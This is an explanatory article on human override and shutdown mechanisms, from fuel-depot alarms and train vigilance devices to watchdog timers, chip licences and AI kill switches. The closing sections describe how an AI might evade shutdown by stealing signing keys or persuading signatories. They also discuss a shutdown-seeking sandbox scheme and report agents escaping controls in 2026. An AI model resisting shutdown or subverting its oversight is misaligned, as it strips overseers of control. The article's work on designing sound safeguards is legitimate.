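# Human override and emergency shutdown of automated systems when operators can no longer intervene

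## What an override is and how operators lose the ability to use it

An override is a human action that replaces or cancels what an automated system is doing. Examples include a pilot disconnecting the autopilot, a plant operator shutting a valve that the control computer has left open, and an engineer revoking the password of an AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools and outside services). Most automated systems depend on somebody being able to do this. The machine handles the routine, and a person stands by to deal with whatever its designers did not foresee and, if all else fails, to shut it down. Engineers, regulators and psychologists have studied this arrangement for decades, mainly in aircraft, railways and process plants. Much of their work concerns its weak point, the person standing by. That person may be out of the room, notice too late, have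 forgotten how to do the job by hand, or have no working control within reach.

### A tank with a stuck gauge

A fuel depot is a simple example of the problem. Petrol flows by pipeline into a storage tank. A gauge measures the level, a control system stops the flow at a set height, and alarms sound if the level rises past it. If the gauge sticks when the tank is two-thirds full, petrol keeps flowing in. The control room screen shows a steady, safe level, the control system leaves the valve open, and the alarms stay silent because they all depend on the stuck gauge.

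Something very similar happened on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, a large oil depot in Hertfordshire, near London. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, the gauge on Tank 912 froze at 03:05. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, was meant to close the pipeline valves automatically, but it did not work. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Supervisors were on duty throughout, including the two and a half hours between the gauge freezing and the first spill.

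### Stopping, taking over and correcting

The word "override" covers three things that a supervisor might do about such a tank, and they make very different demands.

The supervisor can stop the system by closing the inlet or getting the pipeline shut off. An emergency stop is a control that does this at once, whatever the system's other instructions. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous technology, quotes the international standard for such controls, ISO 13850, under which "a single human action" sets one off. The supervisor can act on a suspicion, without knowing the true level or why the screen looks odd. Stopping does take some nerve, because it usually has a downside. Staff at Buncefield understood that two of the three incoming pipelines had priority, since slowing or stopping them might bring the site a financial penalty.

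Taking over is harder because filling continues and the supervisor has to do the control system's job for as long as the delivery lasts. The supervisor must measure the level by some other means, work out how many minutes remain, and shut the valve or switch to another tank at the right moment. This takes manual skill, which fades without use, as Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation*.

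Correcting leaves the automation in charge and changes one thing that is wrong. The Buncefield supervisors did this often. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times between the end of August and the night of the fire, and sometimes they freed it by "stowing" it, raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. But to correct a reading, a person needs to know the right value from another source. For the two pipelines with priority, the supervisors had no separate display of the flow rate, or even of whether the line was running. They could try to infer the flow from how fast the tank was filling, but that meant relying on the gauge. Correction also leaves the underlying fault in place. Nobody properly established why this gauge stuck, and each successful stowing probably made the fault seem more tolerable than it was.

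Process engineers also use "override" to mean nearly the opposite. An "input override" on a safety system disables the signal from one of its sensors. "Bypass" is a clearer name, because this action removes a protection while the other three supply one.

A stop is useful only if it leaves the system in a safe state, meaning that the halted system does no further harm and can stay as it is. For the tank, the safe state is a closed inlet with the petrol below the rim. Manual fallback is the ability to keep a service going by hand after the automated system has stopped. Perez describes an imagined case with a stop but no manual fallback. Someone halts an AI agent that has diverted electricity from a country's desalination plants, but the plants take days to restart and people have no other water.

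### Four ways of being unable to intervene

In the simplest case, the supervisor has gone out to the gate or collapsed at the desk. A dead-man's switch covers this case by stopping the system unless a person keeps signalling that they are present, for instance by holding down a pedal. A vigilance device requires a new response at intervals, so holding down a pedal is not enough. If connected to the tank's inlet valve, either device would stop the filling soon after the signals ended.

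Neither device tests competence, such as whether the operator would recognise a stuck gauge or know which valve to close. A depressed pedal shows only that something is pressing it, and a prompt answered every minute shows only that somebody is awake enough to answer it. The Buncefield supervisors were at work all night, so a dead-man's switch would very likely not have stopped Tank 912 from overflowing.

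The supervisors did not know what was happening. According to the Competent Authority, the control room had a single screen for the gauge data, which showed the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. There is evidence that the supervisors had mixed up which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the line feeding Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them. An operator who knows what is happening can still be too late to intervene. In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations.

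When operators are unaware of a problem or too slow to respond, an independent shutdown system can stop the process automatically, using sensors, logic and actuators separate from the normal controller. The system helps only if it works when needed. The switch on Tank 912 needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the contractors who installed it apparently thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off.

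A supervisor may also see the danger in time but be unable to deal with it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group issued after the fire, notes that an operator on a well-run site may never have met a particular alarm before, and may not know the right response unless training or regular drills cover it. Operators need either practice or a simpler task. Closing a remotely operated valve from the control room is much easier than radioing a colleague, who must then walk to the right part of the site and turn a valve by hand.

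In the remaining case, the operator knows what is happening and what to do, but cannot do it. At Buncefield, people elsewhere controlled two of the three pipelines. To stop one of them in an emergency, the supervisors could telephone another terminal, rely on the independent switch, or get someone to a manual call point on the neighbouring company's site. Their screen showed a red "stop" button that was supposed to close all the valves at the tank, but nobody had ever connected it, and several of the supervisors did not know that.

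Operators can also lack the authority to use a control that works. Perez notes that American federal rules reserve the emergency shutdown of a hazardous chemical process for "qualified operators", while other workers who spot the danger have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. Whoever holds that legal power still needs a control that works.

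An independent shutdown system doesn't need anyone to be present, alert, skilled or authorised, but it can be broken without anyone knowing, and other protections may be failing at the same time. At Buncefield the gauge was unreliable and the switch was inoperable, and each fault made staff more dependent on the other device. An independent shutdown system also only stops a process when a measured quantity crosses a limit. A person is still needed to keep the fuel moving by hand or to correct a single bad decision.

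### What a stop button removes and what it leaves

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* divides an operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting, and requires that there be time for all four before the process passes the "point of no return". Adding recovery gives five steps: notice, diagnose, decide, act and recover. A stop button shortens the time needed to diagnose, decide and act, but hardly affects the time needed to notice the problem or recover from it.

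| Step | At the tank with the stuck gauge | With a working stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the level is flat although petrol is arriving | Still needed |
| Diagnose | Tell a stuck gauge from a paused delivery | Mostly unnecessary, if a stop is harmless whatever the cause |
| Decide | Choose between closing the inlet, diverting the petrol and phoning the pipeline's controllers | Reduced to whether to press |
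| Act | Close the right valves, or send someone to do it | One movement, then a wait for the valves |
| Recover | Find the true level, repair the gauge, restart | Still needed |

Designers can calculate how much time an operator has to do all this. The guidance gives the example of a tank 20 metres high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the level by about 4 centimetres a minute. The designers allow two minutes for the automatic trip to stop the flow, so they set it 8 centimetres below the top. They allow five minutes for the operator's alarm, so they set it another 20 centimetres lower. Within those five minutes somebody has to hear the alarm, understand it, choose a response and carry it out, and the flow has to stop completely. Another company in the guidance, whose tank had no automatic trip, timed its staff in emergency exercises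 and then adopted a cautious response time of ten minutes for all its tanks.

Five minutes may be optimistic. The guidance tells designers to consider newcomers and experienced staff who have never seen this alarm, not only people who already know the right response. It also tells them to assume that an ordinary alarm, together with the person answering it, will fail at least one time in ten. It advises caution about counting the alarm as a protection at all if the operator may have to consult a supervisor first.

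All of these allowances start when an alarm sounds, so they never start if a stuck gauge keeps the alarm from sounding. At Buncefield, 152 minutes passed between the reading freezing and the tank overflowing, about thirty times the five-minute allowance, but nobody noticed the problem. A working stop button would not have helped until someone did. Even then, the Competent Authority thought the valves might have taken several minutes to close, and at 900 cubic metres an hour, another 15 cubic metres would have entered the tank each minute.

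People who notice a danger do not always use the override. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts, from press reports of the surveillance video, that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and left. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was visible, and pressing the button required neither skill nor permission. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another person that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but they suggest that people can fail to use a control even when they are free to use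 it.

Operators can stop a system without diagnosing the fault only if stopping is nearly always safer than carrying on, as it is for an escalator. In a refinery, cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to the pressure, heat and chemistry inside can cause the release the operator wanted to prevent, so somebody has to understand the state of the plant before choosing how to stop it. Fuel tanks are more like escalators in this respect, but a valve that closes too abruptly can still send a pressure surge back along the pipework, and under the guidance, designers should prevent this.

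People still have to manage the recovery, however well the emergency shutdown works. Before letting more petrol into the tank, someone has to find out how much is actually in it and why the gauge stuck. The guidance therefore rules out shut-off valves that reset automatically after a trip.

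## Dead-man's switches and vigilance devices

The simplest dead-man's switch is a control that somebody has to hold. Many lawn mowers have a lever along the handlebar that the user squeezes to keep the engine running. If the user trips, faints or walks away, a spring pushes the lever back and the engine stops. The software equivalent is a timer that halts a program when an expected signal fails to arrive.

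A boat's kill cord needs less effort. The helmsman clips one end to a leg or lifejacket, and the other end holds the engine switch in the running position. If the helmsman goes overboard, the cord pulls free and the engine cuts out before the empty boat can circle back. But the cord responds only to distance, so the engine keeps running if the helmsman faints in the seat.

Train drivers have to hold a dead-man's control for hours, and the Tangara trains that entered service around Sydney in 1988 gave them two ways to do it. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the official report on a later accident, the driver could either hold the handle of the power controller in a twisted position or use one or both feet to hold a pedal in a central position. Letting go of the handle with no foot on the pedal cut the power and applied the emergency brakes.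 Pressing the pedal too hard did the same, presumably because a driver who collapses may slump onto the pedal rather than release it.

### Letting go and gripping tighter

Robots raise a similar problem for operators who are awake. A technician who teaches a robot its movements often stands within reach of the arm, holding a control box called a pendant. If the arm lurches, the technician may drop the pendant or clench it. Tests have shown both reactions, according to the American robot safety standard ANSI/RIA R15.06, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*. An ordinary held button would stop the robot if the technician dropped the pendant, but keep it moving if the technician clenched it.

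The standard therefore requires a switch with three positions. When no one is pressing the switch, the robot cannot move. A moderate squeeze brings the switch to a middle position, which the operator can feel as a click or resistance. This position allows the robot to move but does not start it. Squeezing harder pushes the switch past the middle and stops the robot again. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that the design uses a startled person's reflex to stop the machine.

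As a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes through the middle position again, and the robot could resume moving while the technician is still recovering from the fright. On Banner Engineering's *Safety Enabling Device*, the contacts stay open during this return, so the user has to let go completely and squeeze again.

### Thirty seconds and two warnings

A control that a train driver must keep holding is tiring to use and easy to defeat with a dead weight. Tangara drivers reported injuries resembling repetitive strain injury. A vigilance device helps with both problems, though less with the strain.

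The German version is the *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or Sifa. *Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3 Systems*, a German engineering thesis on the design and testing of one, reproduces the settings from UIC 641, the International Union of Railways' code for such devices. The Sifa must be active once the train passes 20 km/h. The driver holds down a pedal or button and releases it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver holds it down longer, a buzzer or horn sounds within 2.5 seconds. If the driver still does nothing, the device cuts the power and applies the brakes within another 2.5 seconds. German trains commonly show a warning light for about 2.5 seconds before the sound, although the code treats the light as optional.

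If the driver's foot comes off the pedal and stays off, the sound starts within 2.5 seconds and the brakes come on within five, regardless of the 30-second timer. The Sifa is thus an ordinary dead-man's pedal with a timer added. Before the brakes come on, the driver can cancel the process by pressing or briefly lifting the pedal. Afterwards, the driver must also take another action, such as releasing the brake or restoring power, so that a single foot movement can't restart the train.

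At 160 km/h a train covers 44.4 metres a second. If the driver collapses just after renewing the signal and a foot stays on the pedal, the delay is 30 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 35 seconds, and the train travels 1,556 metres before braking begins. The code's 15 per cent tolerance could increase this to about 1,790 metres. If the driver's foot slips off the pedal, the distance falls to 222 metres. These figures do not include the braking distance.

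The worst-case delay is 35 seconds. If a driver who always lifts the pedal at the last moment collapses at a random point in the cycle, the warnings start 15 seconds later on average, and the average total delay is 20 seconds, or 890 metres. A more conscientious driver, who lifts the pedal every 20 seconds, has a slightly longer average delay because the timer has an average of 20 seconds left at the time of collapse.

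Railways can shorten the interval. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1302/2014* (2014), which the thesis also reproduces, requires trains to have a device whose inactivity limit a workshop can set between 5 and 60 seconds. The table applies intervals across that range to the German design and keeps its five seconds of warnings.

| Interval before the warnings | Longest delay before braking | Distance covered at 160 km/h | Fewest responses per hour |
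|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 65 s | 2.9 km | 60 |
| 30 s | 35 s | 1.6 km | 120 |
| 15 s | 20 s | 0.9 km | 240 |
| 5 s | 10 s | 0.4 km | 720 |

Shortening the interval from 30 seconds to 5 saves more than a kilometre, but the driver has to respond six times as often. False trips, meaning emergency stops when nothing is wrong with the driver, would probably increase too. If an alert driver missed both warnings once in every 100,000 cycles, a rate invented for illustration, the train would brake needlessly about once in 830 hours of driving at 30-second intervals and once in 140 hours at 5-second intervals. Shortening the warnings from five seconds to two instead is not worthwhile, because it saves only 133 metres and leaves an attentive driver much less time to react.

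UIC 641 also lets railways measure distance instead of time, with the distance limit set to match the time limit at 100 km/h. If the driver stops responding, the train then covers at most 972 metres before braking, whatever its speed. At 160 km/h the driver has to respond about every 19 seconds, and at 50 km/h only once a minute. This seems a better use of the driver's effort, since a driver's collapse does the most damage at high speed.

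### Waterfall

On 31 January 2003 a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, accelerated under full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport found a high probability that a medical condition had incapacitated the driver shortly after departure. The Special Commission into the accident concluded that he had suffered a cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had held the dead-man's pedal in place.

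The pedal's mechanism makes this believable. Investigators tested the pedals on the crashed train and five others, and found that setting one took between 84 and 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kilograms. The pedal then stayed set until the force fell below a threshold of between 39 and 54 newtons, so a relaxed leg had to supply only about half the force used to set it. The railway had never specified a minimum release force.

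The investigators then recruited three police volunteers of the driver's height and weight and had them sit limply at the controls of a simulator. Drivers heavier than 110 kilograms could hold the pedal involuntarily with both feet forward. A person of the driver's build, about 118 kilograms, could do it with one foot and crossed legs, or with a knee or shoe caught under the console or heater. The investigators reproduced some of these results on a moving train. A limp hand could also sometimes keep the twist handle set.

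The railway had known about this since November 1988, when one of its own instructors reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal down. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the effect, then conceded in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Another twelve years of letters and risk assessments did not improve the pedal's safety function. After the accident, the manufacturer's solicitors argued that no pedal could be free of limitations and that the railway's specification had not asked for one. Their point about pedals was fair, but it was a reason to add another kind of check.

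Drivers tested the system every day, and the crashed train's system also passed its tests after the accident. The routine checks confirmed that the system operated, but not that an unconscious person would release the pedal.

The same railway already had vigilance devices on its locomotives and several other fleets, but on none of its suburban trains. The driver's last action was probably to apply full power, about 68 seconds before the train passed the signal that investigators used to time its run. With the German settings, the brakes would have come on after 35 seconds at most, about half a minute before the train reached that signal. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the device on the railway's double-deck intercity trains would have slowed this train enough to prevent the accident. The NSW Ministry of Transport nonetheless warned against treating a vigilance device as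 a complete substitute for a dead-man's control, because on other stretches of line a train could reach overturning speed before even the shortest cycle ended.

### Flagsticks and half-asleep drivers

The investigators also found that conscious drivers had been deliberately defeating the pedal. Some wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal. In a random sample of 29 cars, every one had wear marks where such a stick would fit, and in eight someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the foot well, apparently for grip. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the practice seems to have been common. Witnesses also described elastic bands and bags holding the twist handle.

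Reliability figures would probably not account for a pedal held down with a flagstick, because none of its components is faulty. The European rules require an estimate of how often the device will fail to detect an inactive driver, taking account of component faults, redundancy, software and regular testing.

Under the same rules, a single unchanging action lasting more than 60 seconds counts as inactivity, so a flagstick wedged in place would soon stop the train. The driver must keep responding, but may not have to be fully awake to do so.

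In *The SIFA train function safety circuit* (1983), Peter, Fuchs, Langanke and colleagues argued that a regular, easily noticed signal does not demand sustained attention. They recorded the brain waves of people operating a Sifa in the laboratory and found that people continued to operate it correctly during periods of low alertness. The researchers suggested that trained drivers learn to rouse themselves briefly in time with the Sifa's cycle.

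The group later compared twelve train drivers who were used to the Sifa with twelve truck drivers who were not, under extremely monotonous conditions. Nine of the train drivers fell into light sleep at least once, compared with four of the truck drivers. Yet the truck drivers made all three of the errors that would have triggered an emergency brake. The train drivers' heart rates jumped when they responded after light sleep, which fits the idea that they had learned to wake rhythmically.

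These experiments were small and artificially dull, whereas signals and stations break the monotony of real driving. They are still strong evidence that pressing the pedal correctly does not prove a driver is paying attention. If responses are 30 seconds apart, a train at 160 km/h travels 1.3 kilometres between them, and the driver may be dozing for much of that distance.

A task-linked vigilance device resets its timer whenever the driver moves the power or brake controls. Prompts then come mostly when the driver has been inactive, which reduces the workload and gives the driver less reason to cheat the device. On a long stretch with nothing to adjust, however, the prompts come as regularly as they would if the controls didn't reset the timer.

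Another approach is to make the timing unpredictable. After serious accidents in which drivers had fallen asleep but kept working the pedal, the East German railway introduced a Sifa with a light that came on at random times and distances, which the driver had to acknowledge with a button. The current German standard, VDE (2016), lists four types of Sifa, including an *Aufforderungs-Sifa*, or "prompting" Sifa. Random prompts ought to make it harder for drivers to keep responding in rhythm while dozing. The brain-wave experiments used the regular cycle, so they didn't measure how much harder. A driver could also still learn to press the button when the light comes on without looking at the track.

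### Hands on the wheel, eyes on the road

Many cars can now steer within a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Under the UN regulation on these driver control assistance systems, they do not completely take over the driving, and the driver remains responsible. The car therefore must check that the driver is still supervising.

The older check of driver attention uses sensors that detect a slight turning force on the steering wheel or the touch of a hand. The car issues warnings if they detect nothing for too long. This is a held control with a time limit, and a driver can satisfy it while reading a phone. The newer check uses a camera aimed at the driver's face and software that estimates where the eyes are pointing and whether the lids are closing. If the driver ignores the warnings, some cars slow down and stop by themselves.

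The case for cameras rests largely on timing. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, a critique by the European Transport Safety Council, cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 130 km/h a car covers 72 metres in two seconds. An interval of 30 seconds, tolerable on a railway with signals and a clear track, would be far too long on a motorway. The drivers in that study were steering for themselves, so it did not measure how risky the same glance is when the car is holding its lane.

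Assistance may also make the driver harder to monitor. In an experiment that recorded drivers' brain activity while they drove, drivers showed more fatigue and loss of vigilance with partial automation, and the brain recordings revealed the decline earlier than driving behaviour did. A system that relies on detecting clumsy steering will therefore tend to react late, and it has less driver input to measure when the car does most of the steering.

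Car-safety ratings are beginning to reflect these differences. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft test protocol for 2026, treats transient driver states separately from lasting ones and has a further section on how the vehicle responds. A glance at a phone and a medical collapse call for different responses, but a steering sensor may register both only as hands off the wheel.

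### Awake and going too fast

A camera can detect whether a driver's eyes are open and pointed at the road, which a pedal cannot do, but it cannot detect whether the driver has understood what is there. ETSC cites a 2019 Dutch Safety Board report that found drivers overestimated and misunderstood their assistance systems. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake for an obstacle may attentively watch it approach and do nothing.

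On 1 November 1918, a rapid-transit train carrying about 650 people entered a sharply curved tunnel near Malbone Street in Brooklyn much too fast and derailed, killing at least 93. The disaster encouraged wider use of dead-man's controls, but the motorman was conscious and driving the train, so he could have held down a spring-loaded handle all the way into the curve or answered a prompt every 30 seconds. To prevent the derailment, a device would have had to compare the train's speed with the limit for the curve and apply the brakes itself. Such a device would also have had reason to brake at Waterfall, regardless of the position of the driver's foot.

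## Watchdog timers and expiring permissions in software and AI

The simplest dead-man's switch in software is a watchdog timer, a counter that runs down from, say, two seconds. The program has to reset the counter before it reaches zero. If the program crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, it doesn't reset the counter, and the timer restarts the processor or halts the machine that the processor controls.

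A badly placed reset defeats the timer much as the Waterfall driver's legs defeated the pedal. If a programmer puts the reset in a background routine that runs every half-second, the main program can freeze while the routine keeps resetting the timer. It is safer to reset the timer only when every important task has recently finished a round of work. Some watchdogs also trip if a reset comes too early, because a program that is skipping its work may reach the reset too soon.

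A heartbeat is a short message that one machine sends another at regular intervals to show that it is still working. Commonly, a worker machine sends heartbeats to a supervising program, which starts a replacement if they stop. This keeps a service running, but it is a poor way to stop a worker, because a supervising program that has lost contact with a running worker can't deliver a stop command either. For a safe stop, the supervising program has to send heartbeats to the worker, and the worker needs its own timer to halt it when none arrives.

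A short-lived credential is a digital pass that a program presents when it uses a database, a payment system or some other service. An issuing server signs the pass with an expiry time, perhaps an hour ahead, after which the service rejects it. Nobody has to find the program or send it anything. An AI agent with an expired pass can't make another payment, but it can keep computing and using any service that doesn't require the pass, and its earlier orders remain in effect. A service that checks passes only at login may also let an open session run well beyond the expiry time.

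### Chips that need a licence to run

Permissions can also expire in the hardware that runs AI systems. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes an "operating licence" for the specialised chips in AI data centres. A security module would stop the chip from working without a current key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The most promising early use is against smuggling, since a chip that reached a forbidden buyer would stop working when its licence ran out.

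*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, because a single module would give an attacker a single target. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs it with a secret key and returns it as the licence. If the signature is valid, the block raises its allowance by a set amount. Each operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip again.

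An old licence cannot be reused because every request includes a new random number. The block holds only the public half of the key, so the chip contains no secret to extract. Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

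Petrie chose expiry over a stop command because no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip that somebody has shielded and disconnected from the internet. An honest owner without a connection can still renew the licence. Under the firmware version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), someone could carry the new licence into the data centre on a physical drive.

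| Mechanism | Source of the renewal | What checks it | What stops without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog timer | The program itself | A timer separate from the program | The processor, or the machine it controls |
| Heartbeat to a worker | A supervising program, or a person using one | A timer on the worker | The worker |
| Short-lived credential | An issuing server | Each service the program uses | Access to those services |
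| Chip licence | The manufacturer, a regulator or several governments | Circuits or firmware on the chip | The chip, or most of its speed |

The last entry allows for milder designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip with an expired licence runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance.

### How many missed signals to allow

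Networks lose messages, so a system that halts at the first missing heartbeat will halt often. If a heartbeat is due every 60 seconds and each one has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting lost, a healthy system would halt about 14 times a day.

The chance of losing two particular heartbeats in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Starting afresh after each stop, the system would run for an average of 10,100 minutes before two consecutive misses, which gives about 52 false stops a year. Three consecutive misses would take about 1.01 million minutes on average, so waiting for a third miss would reduce false stops to roughly one every two years but delay a necessary stop by a minute.

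| Consecutive misses before a stop | Longest delay | False stops a year, independent losses | False stops a year, same losses in ten-minute outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 min | 5,256 | 526 |
| 2 | 2 min | 52 | 526 |
| 3 | 3 min | 0.5 | 526 |
| 4 | 4 min | 0.005 | 526 |

The last column keeps the average loss at 1 per cent but groups the lost heartbeats into ten-minute outages. That makes about 526 outages a year, each of which stops the system for any allowance of up to ten misses. Real networks probably fall between the two columns, with stray losses on most days and an occasional failed router or cut cable that blocks all heartbeats for a while. Allowing a third miss deals with the stray losses but not with a five-minute outage.

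The independence assumption also makes frequent heartbeats look better than they are. With a heartbeat every 20 seconds and a stop after four misses, the longest delay falls to 80 seconds and the same calculation gives one false stop in 64 years. But a fault that loses one message is often still there 20 seconds later, when the next is due. A better approach is to set the time limit longer than nearly all past outages, provided the system can safely run unsupervised for that long.

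Outages also stop many machines at once. A technician can restart a thousand machines one by one if each stops at random once a year, but if they all depend on one renewal server, its failure stops them in the same minute.

For chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken link or send the licences by satellite, but a thief could also use stolen chips for those few days. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so if a storm cut both the electricity and the network, the chips would stay disabled after the electricity came back, even if their licences had been renewed that morning.

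### Who renews

An expiring permission works as a dead-man's switch for the operator only if a person has to renew it. If a server renews an agent's permission every hour without asking anyone, the renewals show only that the server is working, and they will continue when no operator is present. The expiry can still stop a stolen chip or a worker that has lost its connection.

Manual renewal does check that a person is present, but there may be far too many renewals. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips, each with a thousand blocks that need two licences a day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. At most, a person could approve them in batches or approve the rule a server uses to sign them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would allow chips to check in either digitally or through a procedure that people run.

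Even one approval a day adds up to more than 1,800 in five years, nearly all for systems with nothing wrong. Train drivers in the Sifa experiments kept responding correctly during light sleep, and an official who has never had a reason to refuse a licence could easily sign just as automatically.

OpenAI's procedure for suspicious agents also favours stopping. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Because staff have to do the pausing, the procedure is of little use if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

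Requiring several people to approve a renewal makes a careless or corrupt one less likely but causes more accidental stops. In an invented example, each of five signatories is unreachable on 5 per cent of days and would approve half of the requests that deserve refusal. If all five must sign, only 3 per cent of bad requests get through, but the system goes without a licence on 83 days a year. If any three are enough, the system goes without a licence on about one day every two and a half years, but half of the bad requests get through. If one is enough, almost every bad request succeeds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes an option of this kind, which accepts a licence from any of a set of governments. These figures also assume that the signatories act independently, which they do not if they rely on each other to read the request. Ansari likens multi-party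 approval to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons and lists the unresponsive signatory among its unsolved problems.

Another option is to make renewal conditional on passing a check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests granting a time-limited licence after an audit, so that if a developer breaks the rules, a regulator can withdraw the licence by not renewing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would tie renewal to chips reporting their activity or location. The check has to be recent, because if the server only looks up whether the developer passed an audit last January, renewal is automatic again.

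The two kinds of renewal can work together. A server might renew a pass every hour while its checks succeed, but only if a named person has approved the system's continued operation within the past week. A failed check would stop the system within an hour, and the person's absence would stop it within a week. Weekly approval is also infrequent enough that the person might read the reports before giving it.

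### An AI system with the goal of shutting itself down

All these schemes assume that the system doesn't interfere with its own renewals. But a capable AI system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to interfere, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Such a system might steal the signing key or persuade a signatory to approve a renewal.

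*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) explores the opposite arrangement, building on earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter and by Goldstein and Robinson. Developers would give the AI the primary goal of being shut down, and the secondary goal of doing useful work if it can't achieve the first. They would make shutdown difficult enough that a weak system gives up and does the work, while a dangerously strong one manages to switch itself off.

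The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are enclosed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. The developers make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one weak on purpose and put a simple off switch just outside it. Any ability that would worry them should also be enough to open the inner sandbox. For example, if they fear unrestricted web access, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down the first time it visits. If they fear manipulation, they can let the AI open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about what other people believe, which are easier than manipulating someone.

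Conitzer raises most of the objections himself. An AI with this goal might take a destructive route to shutdown, or first create other AI systems to keep it off. It might delay shutdown while it changes the world to improve its chances of success. It might also spend its time looking for ways to shut down instead of working, though Conitzer thinks developers could set things up so that giving up soon becomes its better option. Training may also fail to instil the intended goal. A model that has learned to always complete every task could postpone shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, possibly making major changes to the world in the process.

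People could defeat the scheme as well. After a shutdown, they might restart the system with a stronger inner sandbox, and keep strengthening the sandbox until the system was too dangerous to contain. Or they might depend on an AI for years before it worked out how to switch itself off. Conitzer's partial remedy for the second problem is to use puzzles that a system solves either immediately or never.

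He also sketches a proof that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, some lesser set is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers will test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger. It also assumes that this system will go straight to the switch and that the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

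The last assumption seems the least likely to hold. The closest real event is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system afterwards, which is sensible but falls far short of what the proof requires. Conitzer presents the idea as an addition to other safeguards, and it can be no more than that until someone tests whether a capable model would press the switch and do nothing else.

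### Chip licences in 2026

Engineers routinely use watchdogs, heartbeats and expiring credentials. Chip licences exist commercially in a weak form. Intel sells On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee, and CNAS reports that firms already use hardware operating licences in some commercial settings. The H100 has several of the parts needed for chip licensing, including keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and a way to prove remotely what the chip is running. The designers of these parts were generally not trying to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip in a laboratory.

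Estimates of the remaining work depend on which attackers the system must resist. In an earlier design, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie thought a firmware update could potentially let existing chips support licences within a year, if they had certain fairly common security features. CNAS estimated 18 months to four years for tamper-resistant hardware, and Ansari cites a further four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

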